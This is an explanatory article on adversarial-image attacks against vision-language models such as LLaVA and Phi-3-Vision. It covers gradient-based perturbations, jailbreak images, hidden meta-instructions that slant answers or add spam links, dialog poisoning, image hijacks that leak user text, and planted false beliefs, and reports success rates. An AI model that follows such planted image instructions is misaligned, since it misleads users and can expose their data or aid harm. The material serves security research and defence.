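# Adversarial meta-instructions and jailbreak attacks against vision-language models such as LLaVA and Phi-3

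## What is a vision-language model, and how can an image attack it?

A vision-language model (VLM) combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can take both images and text as input and respond in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph, a price chart or a scanned letter and ask a question about it. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) traces the idea back to systems that captioned pictures or answered questions about them. Most of these systems were built for one task and trained on fairly small datasets. Current VLMs instead start with a large language model that already handles text well and add image input.

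A vision-language model processes the picture and the question together, so whoever controls the picture has some control over the answer. Researchers have built two kinds of attack that exploit this. One slants the answers that an unsuspecting user gets, and the other makes a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Both depend on how a picture is converted into a form that a language model can process.

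### One picture's path through LLaVA

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant. LLaVA is an open model, so anyone can download, inspect and run its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). It connects an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing language model, Vicuna, through a thin layer. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which has a slightly larger connecting layer and takes higher-resolution images. The figures that follow are for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, whose language model has 7 billion parameters.

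The encoder first cuts the picture into a grid of square patches. LLaVA-1.5 takes in images of 336 by 336 pixels and uses patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of tyre also contains information about the surrounding car. The resulting vectors are the picture's visual tokens. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) also reports 576 visual tokens for LLaVA-1.5.

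CLIP's vectors are already related to language. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet and rewarding the encoder for matching each picture to its own text. But the vectors are the wrong size for Vicuna. According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), each CLIP vector has 1,024 numbers, while Vicuna works with vectors of 4,096.

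The connecting layer, or projector, makes the conversion. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix W:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here X_v is the picture, g is the encoder, Z_v is the encoder's output, and H_v is the converted visual tokens, which have the same number of dimensions as the vectors that represent words. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network.

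Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix W, keeping the image encoder and the language model fixed. They used about 595,000 captioned pictures and trained W until the language model could reproduce the captions from the converted vectors. They compare this stage to training "a compatible visual tokenizer" for the language model. In a second stage, they kept the encoder fixed and trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures.

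The user's question takes a shorter route. The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a stored vector for each. Then it strings the two sets of vectors together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, write the whole process in one line:

$$\theta(p, x) = \theta_{dec}\left(\theta^{T}_{enc}(p) \oplus \theta^{I}_{enc}(x)\right) = y$$

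The text encoder processes the prompt p, and the image encoder processes the image x. The sign ⊕ joins the two results end to end, and the language decoder θ_dec turns the joined sequence into the answer y. In LLaVA, the image encoder in this formula consists of CLIP and the projector. The order of image and text matters little, because LLaVA's training data placed the image sometimes before the first question and sometimes after it.

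The decoder does not produce y in one go. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. For an answer of L tokens, the probability of the whole is therefore a product:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{instruct}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v, X_{instruct,<i}, X_{a,<i}\right)$$

X_a is the answer, X_instruct is the user's instructions so far, and x_i is the next token. The picture X_v appears in every factor, so an altered picture can affect every word of the reply. It can also affect replies to later questions, as long as the picture stays in the conversation's sequence.

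LLaVA is old by the standards of the field, but its design is still in use. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same sequence of encoder, projector, joining and language model as the standard design, and *AuroraEdge-V-2B* (2026) lists the much stronger Qwen2.5-VL series among the models built on it. Some models modify this design. Qwen3-VL, for example, compresses its visual tokens and also feeds visual information into intermediate layers of the language model, so the image no longer enters at a single point.

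### Phi-3-Vision

Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision is a smaller open model with the same basic design as LLaVA. Its catalogue entry, *Phi 3 vision 128k instruct*, lists 4.2 billion parameters across an image encoder, a connector, a projector and the language model Phi-3 Mini. The web page for the *Phi-3 Technical Report* adds that the encoder is based on CLIP, like LLaVA's, and that the model joins visual tokens to text tokens before the language model processes them.

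The revised version of the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) covers Phi-3.5-Vision, which has 4.2 billion parameters, like its predecessor Phi-3-Vision. Only about 0.3 billion of these belong to its image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, the type that the original LLaVA used. Nearly all the rest belong to the language model, phi-3.5-mini. Phi-3.5-Vision differs from LLaVA-1.5 mainly in how it handles large pictures. It splits a picture into a grid of blocks, encodes the blocks and joins their tokens into one sequence, while LLaVA-1.5 in its basic form works from one picture of fixed size.

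### Safety training

A language model is first trained only to predict the next token of internet text. After this training, it may ignore instructions, and it can reproduce abuse or dangerous advice from the text. Developers therefore use safety training to make it refuse harmful requests and behave as they intend.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the two most common alignment methods at the time. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many instructions paired with the responses they want, which can include refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of several responses is better, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and developers then adjust the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly.

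The LLaVA models used in attack experiments differ in how they learned to refuse. Vicuna learned from instruction tuning on conversations collected from ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues tested a LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which was trained with both instruction tuning and RLHF and which they considered the most thoroughly safety-trained open language model then available. Zhang and colleagues also used a LLaVA built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. In either case, LLaVA's refusals come mostly from the language model's earlier training on text. The examples that Liu and colleagues generated for LLaVA, using GPT-4 as a text-only model, were about describing and discussing pictures.

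Microsoft included pictures in the safety training of Phi-3.5-Vision. It used supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate scoring model. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* compares the model with a version trained without the safety data. The safety data raised the score from 4.66 to 9.10 on VLGuard, a public test of safety with pictures scored from 0 to 10, and from 3.56 to 5.44 on RTVLM, another public test. Both tests used ordinary requests and pictures that nobody had computed to make the model fail. Microsoft acknowledges that the model still sometimes answers requests it should decline, such as requests to decipher certain captchas.

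### Adversarial images and the perturbation limit

An adversarial image is an image altered by computation to make a model misbehave. Researchers had known for about a decade before the first attacks on LLaVA that tiny changes to a photograph could make an image classifier, a network that only assigns labels, give it almost any label they chose. An attacker can only make a classifier give the wrong label, but can aim for far more kinds of misbehaviour in a VLM because it writes free text.

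Experimenters usually fix in advance how much the attacker may change, and this perturbation limit goes by the letter ε. In its commonest form it applies to each colour value separately. A digital picture stores every pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the limit requires

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every colour value } i$$

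At ε = 32/255, an attacker can raise or lower each color value in the image by at most 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 12.5% of the full range. A red value of 100, for example, can become anything from 68 to 132. The attacker can change all the values at once, raising some and lowering others.

That is not a very strict limit, and ε is only a rough guide to what people notice. Some researchers instead limit the overall size of the change, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot and leave others almost alone. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharif and others in which people found a change with an L2 norm of 6 less noticeable than one at 16/255 per colour value. Some experiments set no limit at all. A limit matters when a third party plants a picture on a website and needs it to look normal, but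 not when a user is trying to break a model's restrictions and has nobody to hide the picture from.

Attackers usually compute the change with projected gradient descent. The attacker starts with an image and a target output, runs the model, and measures the error, meaning how improbable the model makes the target output. The attacker then computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would reduce the error. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that reduces the error and clips any value that has passed the limit back to it. These steps are repeated until the model gives the target output or the error stops falling.

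This works on a VLM because the encoder, projector and language model are all smooth enough calculations for the gradient to pass from the next-token probabilities back to the pixels. The attacker changes only the picture and leaves the model's weights alone.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did much to make the method standard. They worked with classifiers, where the attacker raises the error on the correct label instead of lowering the error on a wanted output. When they started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final errors for each picture clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggested that the search rarely gets stuck at a solution much worse than the others it could find, and they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their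 evidence comes from small networks for handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so it gives some reason to trust the method on VLMs but doesn't prove that it works as well there.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

Attackers also try the same thing with text, but projected gradient descent needs small steps, which words don't allow. Changing a pixel's colour value from 100 to 101 hardly alters the picture, so an attacker can treat pixel values as continuous even though they are technically discrete. With text, there is nothing between "cat" and "car" that a user could type, and an attacker can't tell from a gradient that points halfway from one to the other which actual word would help. The attacker has to try out substitutions, guided only loosely by the gradient.

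Qi and colleagues put numbers on the two search spaces. In MiniGPT-4, another open VLM of 2023, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. It has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 colour values with 256 possibilities each:

$$256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

Text of the same length, drawn from a dictionary of 10,000 words, allows (10⁴)³² = 10¹²⁸ combinations. Even with a perturbation limit of 32/255, each colour value can still take up to 65 settings, which allows up to about 10^272,894 images.

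The number of possible images doesn't show that an attack is easy to find. A huge space could contain no working attacks, or many that can't be found in practice. Many of those pictures also differ so slightly that the encoder turns them into nearly identical vectors. Even 10¹²⁸ possibilities are far too many to search exhaustively. The size of the space helps an attacker only if they also have a gradient to guide the search.

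In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two text-optimisation methods that could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation to make Vicuna produce toxic words. The better method succeeded in at most 8% of attempts. When the researchers optimised images instead, against LLaVA and other VLMs, they succeeded every time.

Low success with text could mean that no working inputs exist, or only that the methods fail to find them. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2, a small older language model, using cases where brute-force search had already found a working input. The better of the two methods succeeded in 11.1% of the cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The methods were therefore missing inputs that existed, so a model's resistance to these text attacks was poor evidence of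 its safety. The researchers conjectured that a better method for text might also succeed.

Qi and colleagues compared the two more directly. On MiniGPT-4, they gave a text attack the same 32 tokens and the same target as their image attack, and about 12 times the computation. The image attack still reached a lower error, even with pixel changes limited to 16/255. They caution that no theorem guarantees that image attacks are easier, and that better discrete search could narrow the gap. They also note that, soon after the first version of their paper, Zou and others published optimised text attacks that worked across several language models. The advantage of pixels is best understood as specific to known search methods.

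### Soft prompts

Pixels also have an advantage in what the language model receives. The model converts a user's typed instruction, which Zhang and colleagues call a hard prompt, into vectors before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of continuous vectors that steers the model as a written instruction would. Developers created soft prompts to adapt a model to a task with little computation. They leave the model unchanged and use gradients to adjust a few vectors at the start of its input.

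Typed text can produce only a limited set of vectors. In Phi-3-mini, each position in a text prompt starts as one of 32,064 vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, and each vector contains 3,072 numbers. A soft prompt can also use vectors that match no token. An outside attacker normally can't exploit this, because chat interfaces accept words and files, not raw vectors.

An image avoids this obstacle because the encoder and projector turn it into the same kind of continuous vectors that make up a soft prompt, and these enter the model's input next to the user's question. An attacker can adjust the vectors indirectly by changing pixels. Only vectors that some permissible image produces are reachable, but LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens, which gives the attacker many vectors to adjust. Qi and colleagues describe their attack as technically the same as prompt tuning, with a harmful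 task in place of a useful one.

### Access and success rates

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute a gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights, as anyone does with an open model. A black-box attacker doesn't have them and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attackers commonly build the adversarial image on an open model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

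Researchers report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the output meets the attacker's aim, as judged by a stated method. These methods differ so much that a 50% rate in one study isn't equivalent to a 50% rate in another. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever a chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the output, though they found a few outputs in which the abuse was followed by a statement that it was a joke. Qi and colleagues read outputs by hand for 40 harmful instructions and used automatic toxicity scores for a larger set. Zhang and colleagues used classifiers to judge sentiment and language, ChatGPT to judge political slant, and an exact string search when the aim was to insert a web link.

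How often the model gives the desired kind of answer without any attack also matters. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attack meant to make LLaVA answer in a neutral tone succeeded 85% of the time, but 84% of the answers were neutral with an unaltered picture.

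## How does a hidden meta-instruction differ from a jailbreak?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the meta-instruction in *Soft Prompts Go Hard*, an earlier version of *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. A meta-instruction is a hidden change to an image that makes a vision-language model's answers serve an attacker's aim while still fitting the image and the question. They call this aim a meta-objective, or spin, and it can be a positive or negative tone, a political slant, a particular language, an advertisement or an added web link.

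Their definition has two conditions. If θ(p, x_δ) is the model's answer to question p about the altered image x_δ, and z is the meta-objective, the attack succeeds when

$$\alpha\left(\theta(p, x_\delta),\, z\right) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \beta\left(p,\, x_\delta,\, \theta(p, x_\delta)\right) = 1$$

The function α equals 1 if the answer has the property z, and 0 otherwise. The function β equals 1 if the answer is an appropriate response to the question about the image. The attacker also wants the perturbed image x_δ to stay within a perturbation limit and look like the original to a person.

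Both conditions can hold at once because a question about a picture usually has many acceptable answers, and some of them may suit the attacker.

### An optimistic reading of a share price

In one example, Zhang and colleagues hide a meta-instruction in a share-price chart. Depending on the instruction, LLaVA interprets the chart positively or negatively, or adds an advertisement or a link to its interpretation.

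Suppose such a chart shows a share that starts the year at $40, climbs to $60 by July and ends December at $50. A user asks how the share has done. A balanced answer would give the 25% gain over the year and mention that the share lost half of its earlier gain after July. An optimistic answer might be that the share gained 25% and finished well above its starting price. This answer meets both conditions because it is optimistic and also answers the question truthfully. "The share rose all year" is just as optimistic, but it fails the second condition because it misdescribes the chart. A cheerful remark about the weather also fails the second condition, because it doesn't answer the question.

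The second condition is fairly weak, since an appropriate answer can still be one-sided. In the experiments, ChatGPT judged whether each answer was relevant to the picture's content and addressed the question, which is a less demanding test than accuracy or balance.

The user in this example is unlikely to notice the slant, because they see only one answer and the model might have given the same one for the unaltered chart. The slant becomes clear only when someone compares many answers about the altered chart with answers about the original.

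### What makes an attack a jailbreak

The word "jailbreak" comes from phones, where it means removing the maker's restrictions so that the owner can install unauthorised software. For language models, Qi and colleagues use it to mean bypassing the limits that alignment training places on a model's output. They assume that the attacker places an adversarial image before a harmful written request that the model would otherwise refuse. The attack succeeds if the model complies.

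A jailbreak therefore depends on a refusal. If a model without safety training answers the same request, there was no refusal to defeat and so no jailbreak. A meta-instruction needs no refusal, and works just as well on a request that any model would happily answer. In their usual forms, the two attacks compare as follows:

| | Hidden meta-instruction | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | A third party who plants the picture | The user |
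| Who is harmed? | The user, who gets slanted information | Mostly other people, if the user acts on the output |
| What does the user notice? | An ordinary-looking answer | The whole attack, having launched it |
| Which safeguard fails? | The model's faithfulness to the user's request | The model's refusal of harmful requests |
| Must the answer fit the picture? | Yes | No |

The last row needs qualification. When Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreak images made with Qi and colleagues' method, ChatGPT judged none of the answers relevant to the picture and question, compared with about 96% for meta-instructions. But those were ordinary questions about the picture, which someone attempting a jailbreak has no reason to ask. A user who types a harmful request wants a reply that addresses the request, but the reply can ignore the picture.

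NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its classification of attacks on AI. It defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the system's main user and lists it under "misuse enablement", where the attacker gets around the system owner's restrictions. A meta-instruction fits NIST's description of an integrity violation, where the attacker makes the system depart from its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker.

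### Indirect prompt injection

A meta-instruction is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides the attack in outside content that an unsuspecting user gives to a model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection for text. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in the same stream, so it can wrongly treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's conversation, because they can put the sentence on a page that the model will retrieve or in text that the user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot.

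Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, extended indirect instruction injection to pictures and recordings. They pointed out that even a chatbot with no internet access is exposed, because its user gives it outside material. An attacker could send a picture with hidden instructions in a marketing email or as the photo on a job application.

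Zhang and colleagues' threat model assumes an attacker who controls the picture and, in the main experiments, knows which VLM the victim uses. The attacker can't change the model and doesn't know what the victim will ask, except that it will concern the picture. A jailbreaker has an easier job in this respect because they choose both the picture and the words.

Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that he kept seeing jailbreaking called "prompt injection". Defenders sometimes have reason to group the attacks together. *VLMGuard* (Du, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) treats meta-instructions and jailbreaks as separate threat models but trains its detector to flag both as malicious prompts.

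### Images that force a fixed sentence

Before meta-instructions, Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered images so that LLaVA or PandaGPT, another open model, would output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as a phishing message, when the user asked for a description. The attacker controls the answer, but the answer doesn't address the user's question, so a user who asks about a chart and gets a fixed, unrelated sentence may well become suspicious.

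They also used the fixed sentence to control the rest of the conversation, which they called dialog poisoning. The image makes the model begin by saying that it will always follow some instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A chatbot processes the conversation so far, including its own statement, before each reply, so it tends to follow that instruction. Its later replies can still describe the picture correctly, so dialog poisoning can meet both of Zhang and colleagues' conditions from the second reply onwards.

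Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that the first reply gives their attack away, because the user can read the instruction in it. A meta-instruction influences the first answer directly and never has to appear in the text. The earlier work was also a proof of concept, with a handful of example conversations, no success rates and no limit on how much the picture could change.

The researchers had first tried to make the image encoder turn a picture into the same vectors as a written instruction. They could not find a picture whose vectors came close enough to those of a given sentence, because the image encoder and the language model's text vectors come from separately trained systems. This mismatch is known as the modality gap. An image can still act like an instruction without resembling any written one, so later attacks targeted the model's output instead.

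### *Image Hijacks*

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, put several of these attacks into one framework, which they called behaviour matching. The attacker specifies a behaviour B, meaning the output wanted for each possible user text. The attacker then searches for an image x̂ that makes the model M behave that way across a large set C of texts:

$$M(\hat{x}, ctx) \approx B(ctx) \quad \text{for all } ctx \in C$$

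The fixed-sentence attack is the simplest case, since B gives the same output for every text. In a second case, the output is a command that emails the user's own text to the attacker. The third is a jailbreak, which the researchers assume the user launches. All the experiments used a LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and the researchers tested each image on texts that they had not used to make it:

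| Perturbation limit | Fixed sentence | Leaked user text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The first two columns count only output that contains the exact sentence or command, so that an attacker could use it unchanged. For the jailbreak, the researchers read 100 replies by hand and counted those that made a reasonable attempt to comply. With no perturbation limit, jailbreak success fell to 64%. Bailey and colleagues suspect that those images were so strongly optimised to produce an agreeable opening that the model didn't go on to answer the request. So whether the reply fits the request matters in a jailbreak too.

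An optimised text attack, which added 32 tokens to the user's words, reached 82% for the jailbreak, not far behind the images, but only 13.5% for the fixed sentence and 0% for the leaked text. The exact-match rule lowered the fixed-sentence score, because most replies contained the target sentence but continued with extra words. Even so, the results suggest that images have the greatest advantage over text when the attacker needs precise output.

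Some aims are hard to specify output by output. To make a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an attacker would need a large set of questions with answers that reflect the false belief. Bailey and colleagues' solution, prompt matching, uses the model itself to supply the behaviour. If p is a written prompt that states the false fact and I is an ordinary picture, they look for an image that satisfies

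$$M(\hat{x}, ctx) \approx M(I,\; p + ctx)$$

The altered image alone should have the same effect as the written prompt. The researchers matched the model's next-token probabilities rather than the words of its answers, because the prompt would not noticeably change those words for most questions, which have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower.

This was harder than forcing a specific sentence. With no limit on the changes, 85% of answers were consistent with a tower in Rome, but this fell to 40% when the changes were limited to 32/255 and to 10% at 16/255. The test had only 20 questions, so each answer counts for five percentage points. Some successful answers went beyond repeating the prompt. For example, the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

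Prompt matching comes closest to a meta-instruction, since the image works as a hidden instruction and the answers vary with the question. The main difference is that a meta-instruction's answers must also fit the picture. The altered picture started as a view of a French village, but the questions were about the Eiffel Tower, so nobody tested whether the model could still describe the picture. The result would have counted as a meta-instruction if the written prompt had asked for an optimistic tone and the answers had still fitted the picture.

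### Instructions written in the picture

An attacker can also write an instruction on the image, perhaps in a colour so faint that people overlook it. This requires no gradients or access to the model's weights, but the model must be able to read text in images. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 couldn't recognise even black words on a white background. A model that reads scanned letters well is more exposed to this attack.

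An instruction written on a chart could produce the same optimistic reading as a meta-instruction. But unlike the pixel changes that carry a meta-instruction, it consists of words that a person who looks closely, or a program that extracts text, can find.

### Cases on the boundary

A jailbreak usually comes from the user, but a third party can plant one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues hid an instruction in a picture of a crying boy that made LLaVA tell an innocent user how to burn down a house. This is an indirect prompt injection because a third party planted the instruction in the image, and it is also a jailbreak because a safety-trained model should refuse to give such advice. NIST defines jailbreaks as direct attacks but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect prompt injection. It is clearer to define a jailbreak as an attack that defeats a model's refusal, whoever the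 attacker is. Under that definition, an image that made a model describe a photograph accurately but in abusive language would be both a jailbreak and a meta-instruction.

A user who asks for a slanted answer is not under attack, even if a meta-instruction would have produced the same answer word for word. For example, a company's press officer might want the most optimistic fair reading of a share-price chart. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, lets users override many default behaviours, including some about style and political neutrality. The two conditions therefore describe the output of an attack, but identifying an attack also requires knowing who chose the slant and whether the user knows about it.

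An added link is harder to classify, because the user can see it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the target answers ended with an invitation to visit a web address for more about the image. That last sentence is fixed, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, but it follows an ordinary answer to the question. The user doesn't know that whoever altered the picture put the link there, and may take it for the model's own recommendation. Greshake and colleagues warned of undisclosed advertisements of this kind, and argued that people may fall for them because a chatbot sounds authoritative and they assume it is impartial. But an added link is easier to notice than a change of tone, since an investment advertisement, for example, would look odd below a description of a holiday photo.

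### Misalignment without a broken refusal rule

An optimistic account of a share price does not break any rule about harmful content. Whether it is an alignment failure depends on what alignment covers. Qi and colleagues describe the goal of alignment as a model that follows users' instructions and is helpful, truthful and harmless. Refusals mainly serve to keep the model harmless. A meta-instruction can leave a model harmless in that sense but make it less helpful and, if its answers omit enough important information, less truthful.

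OpenAI's document treats the two problems as separate risks. One is harmful instructions from users or developers, and the other is misaligned goals, which includes cases where a third party misleads the model. The document also ranks sources of instructions by authority. Images have none by default, so the model should ignore any instruction in a picture unless someone with authority, such as the user, has told it to follow that instruction. By this standard, a model that slants its answer to suit whoever altered the picture is misaligned, even if every sentence in the answer is acceptable.

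One could reasonably object that a rule about ignoring instructions works only if the model can recognise them. It can recognise words written on a picture, but a hidden meta-instruction contains no text. It changes the visual tokens, and with them the probability of each word in the answer. On this view, the fault lies in the model's robustness, meaning its ability to behave normally when someone has tampered with its input, and not in its goals. The user is misled either way, but the distinction affects the remedy. Training a model to disregard instructions from untrusted sources addresses written instructions more directly than hidden ones, and a filter for harmful content would not normally block a positive description of a chart.

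## How are meta-instructions hidden in images, and how well do they work?

The attacker doesn't know which question a user will ask, so Zhang and colleagues collect many plausible questions and obtain slanted answers to them. They then search for one small change to the picture that makes the model likely to give the slanted answer to each question.

Model spinning, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described in 2022, is a precursor to meta-instructions. The attacker retrains a language model so that its output takes on a chosen slant whenever the input contains certain words. With a meta-instruction, the attacker tries to get the same effect from a model they can't change.

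### Slanted answers as targets

Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write the questions and answers. They gave it a picture labeled with its subject and asked for questions about that subject. Then they asked it to answer the questions positively, in French, with a Democratic bias, or according to whichever other meta-objective they were testing. For the two commercial objectives, spam and an added web link, they added a fixed sentence to the end of ordinary English answers.

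For all objectives except these two, the researchers used classifiers to check whether the answers had the intended slant, and regenerated them until at least 80% passed. They kept the remaining failures in the data, so an image that made the model reproduce the target answers perfectly might score only about 80% on the same check.

The last step is projected gradient descent, aimed at the whole set of answers:

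$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i} L\left(\theta(p_i,\, x+\delta),\; y_i^{z}\right) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every colour value } j$$

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change to it, p_i is one of the questions, and y_i^z is the answer to that question with the slant z. The error L is the cross-entropy, which adds up how improbable the model finds each token of the target answer:

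$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\left(y^{z}_{i,t} \mid p_i,\; x+\delta,\; y^{z}_{i,<t}\right)$$

A token that the model is certain to produce adds nothing to the error, and a very improbable one adds a lot.

Because the same δ has to work for every question, it can't encode just one answer. The search instead tends to find a change that pushes the model towards what the answers have in common, such as their tone or language, so the picture acts like a soft prompt. δ could still overfit the training questions, so the researchers tested it on held-out questions.

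### Why the answers still fit the picture

The target answers contain both the picture's content and the slant, and the error covers both. Suppose one target answer about the share-price chart mentions "an encouraging 25% gain". With the original chart, the model might give "encouraging" a 1% probability at that point and "25%" a 60% probability. If each is one token, "encouraging" adds 4.6 to the error and "25%" adds only 0.5.

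A change to the picture that raises the probability of "encouraging" to 20% lowers the error by 3.0. But if the same change makes the chart unreadable to the model, and the probability of "25%" drops to 1%, that adds 4.1 to the error, which outweighs the reduction. The search therefore favours changes that add the slant and leave the content readable.

This is only a tendency. The search minimises a total across the answers, so a better fit in several of them can outweigh a factual error in another. The search also pushes the model towards any mistakes in the target answers, for example if ChatGPT wrongly wrote that the share rose all year.

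Qi and colleagues' method optimizes jailbreak images to produce harmful texts unrelated to the picture, so nothing in the method preserves the model's ability to tell what the picture shows. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, jailbreak and meta-instruction images had the same perturbation limit and looked similar to the originals, so the choice of target texts probably explains the gap in relevance (about 96% for meta-instruction images and none for jailbreak images).

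### The experiments

The revised version of the study, *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, used 15 pictures with 100 questions each, 40 to make the perturbation and 60 to test it. This gives 900 test answers for each combination of model and meta-objective. The three models were LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, another open VLM from 2023.

There were twelve meta-objectives:

- positive, negative or neutral sentiment
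- English, Spanish or French
- formal or informal style
- Republican or Democratic bias
- spam or an added web link

Three of these could hardly show an effect, because the models already tend to answer in English, formally and in a neutral tone. In *Soft Prompts Go Hard*, the earlier version of the study, both tested models answered in English and formally 100% of the time when the images were unaltered.

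For comparison, the researchers also asked each model the same questions with the unaltered picture, once without any instruction and once with a written instruction to answer with the slant. The second comparison indicates how much the model will slant its answers when asked openly, although a third party normally can't add a written instruction to somebody else's conversation.

The held-back questions are a fair but not very hard test of whether the effect extends beyond the training questions, because ChatGPT wrote both sets in response to the same request about the same subject. Real users probably ask more varied questions.

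### Results on LLaVA

These are the shares of LLaVA's answers that had the wanted property in the revised study:

| Meta-objective | No attack | Written instruction | Hidden meta-instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Spam | 0% | 9% | 33% |
| Positive | 13% | 68% | 41% |
| Negative | 3% | 25% | 5% |

The attack clearly worked for the first three meta-instructions. LLaVA never answered in Spanish or added the advertisement by itself, so every such answer is due to the altered picture. Positive answers roughly tripled. The negative meta-instruction barely worked. The rise from 3% to 5% amounts to about 18 answers out of 900. Since those answers concern only 15 pictures, one or two unusual pictures could account for the rise.

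LLaVA may be hard to steer toward negative answers, since even the written instruction produced them only a quarter of the time. MiniGPT-4 was easier to steer that way. In the revised study, hidden instructions raised its share of negative answers from 16% to 33% and its share of positive answers from 18% to 44%.

On LLaVA, hidden meta-instructions worked much better than written ones for Spanish and spam, but much worse for positive and negative sentiment. The hidden instruction added 21 percentage points to the baseline for Spanish and 33 for spam, while the written one added 1 and 9. For positive sentiment, the hidden instruction added 28 points and the written one 55. For negative sentiment, they added 2 and 22. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hidden instructions work about as well as written ones, and better in some cases. They are right about the second point, but the LLaVA figures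 don't fit the first.

Averaged over these four objectives, the gains are similar, at 21 points for hidden instructions and 22 for written ones, but they differ in every row. On LLaVA, hidden instructions work much better than written ones for putting an advertisement in the answer, and much worse for producing a pessimistic reading of a chart.

The written instructions are also an imperfect baseline. The researchers reused the wording they had given ChatGPT to get the target answers. LLaVA might have followed different wording more often, so nine per cent for spam may not be the most that written instructions could achieve.

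### How stable are the figures?

The earlier version of the study reported much stronger effects on LLaVA. Each cell below gives the results for no attack, a written instruction and a hidden one, in that order:

| Meta-objective | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0 / 2 / 34% | 0 / 1 / 21% |
| Spam | 0 / 22 / 91% | 0 / 9 / 33% |
| Positive | 39 / 85 / 66% | 13 / 68 / 41% |
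| Negative | 3 / 63 / 47% | 3 / 25 / 5% |

The method is essentially the same. The earlier version used only five pictures, with 20 test questions each. Each picture therefore made up a fifth of every result, which alone could cause large swings.

Written instructions, which involve no perturbation, also became less successful between the versions, falling from 63% to 25% in the negative case. Something about the pictures, the questions or the scoring must therefore have changed and made LLaVA harder to steer by any means. The revised figures deserve more weight because they come from three times as many pictures and nine times as many test answers. But the success rate for spam fell from 91% to 33% between two versions of one study, so no single rate should be taken as a fixed property of LLaVA.

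Scoring matters most for political bias. In the earlier version, the researchers checked the target answers with a classifier trained on US senators' tweets, which could only choose between Democratic and Republican. They then had ChatGPT judge the model's answers, with the option of finding no bias, so an answer could pass the first check and fail the second. On LLaVA, hidden instructions produced the intended bias in 32% of answers for the Republican side and 22% for the Democratic side. Written instructions had similar success rates of 30% and 21%. Some of the failures may be due to the difference between the two scoring methods.

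### Do the answers stay relevant?

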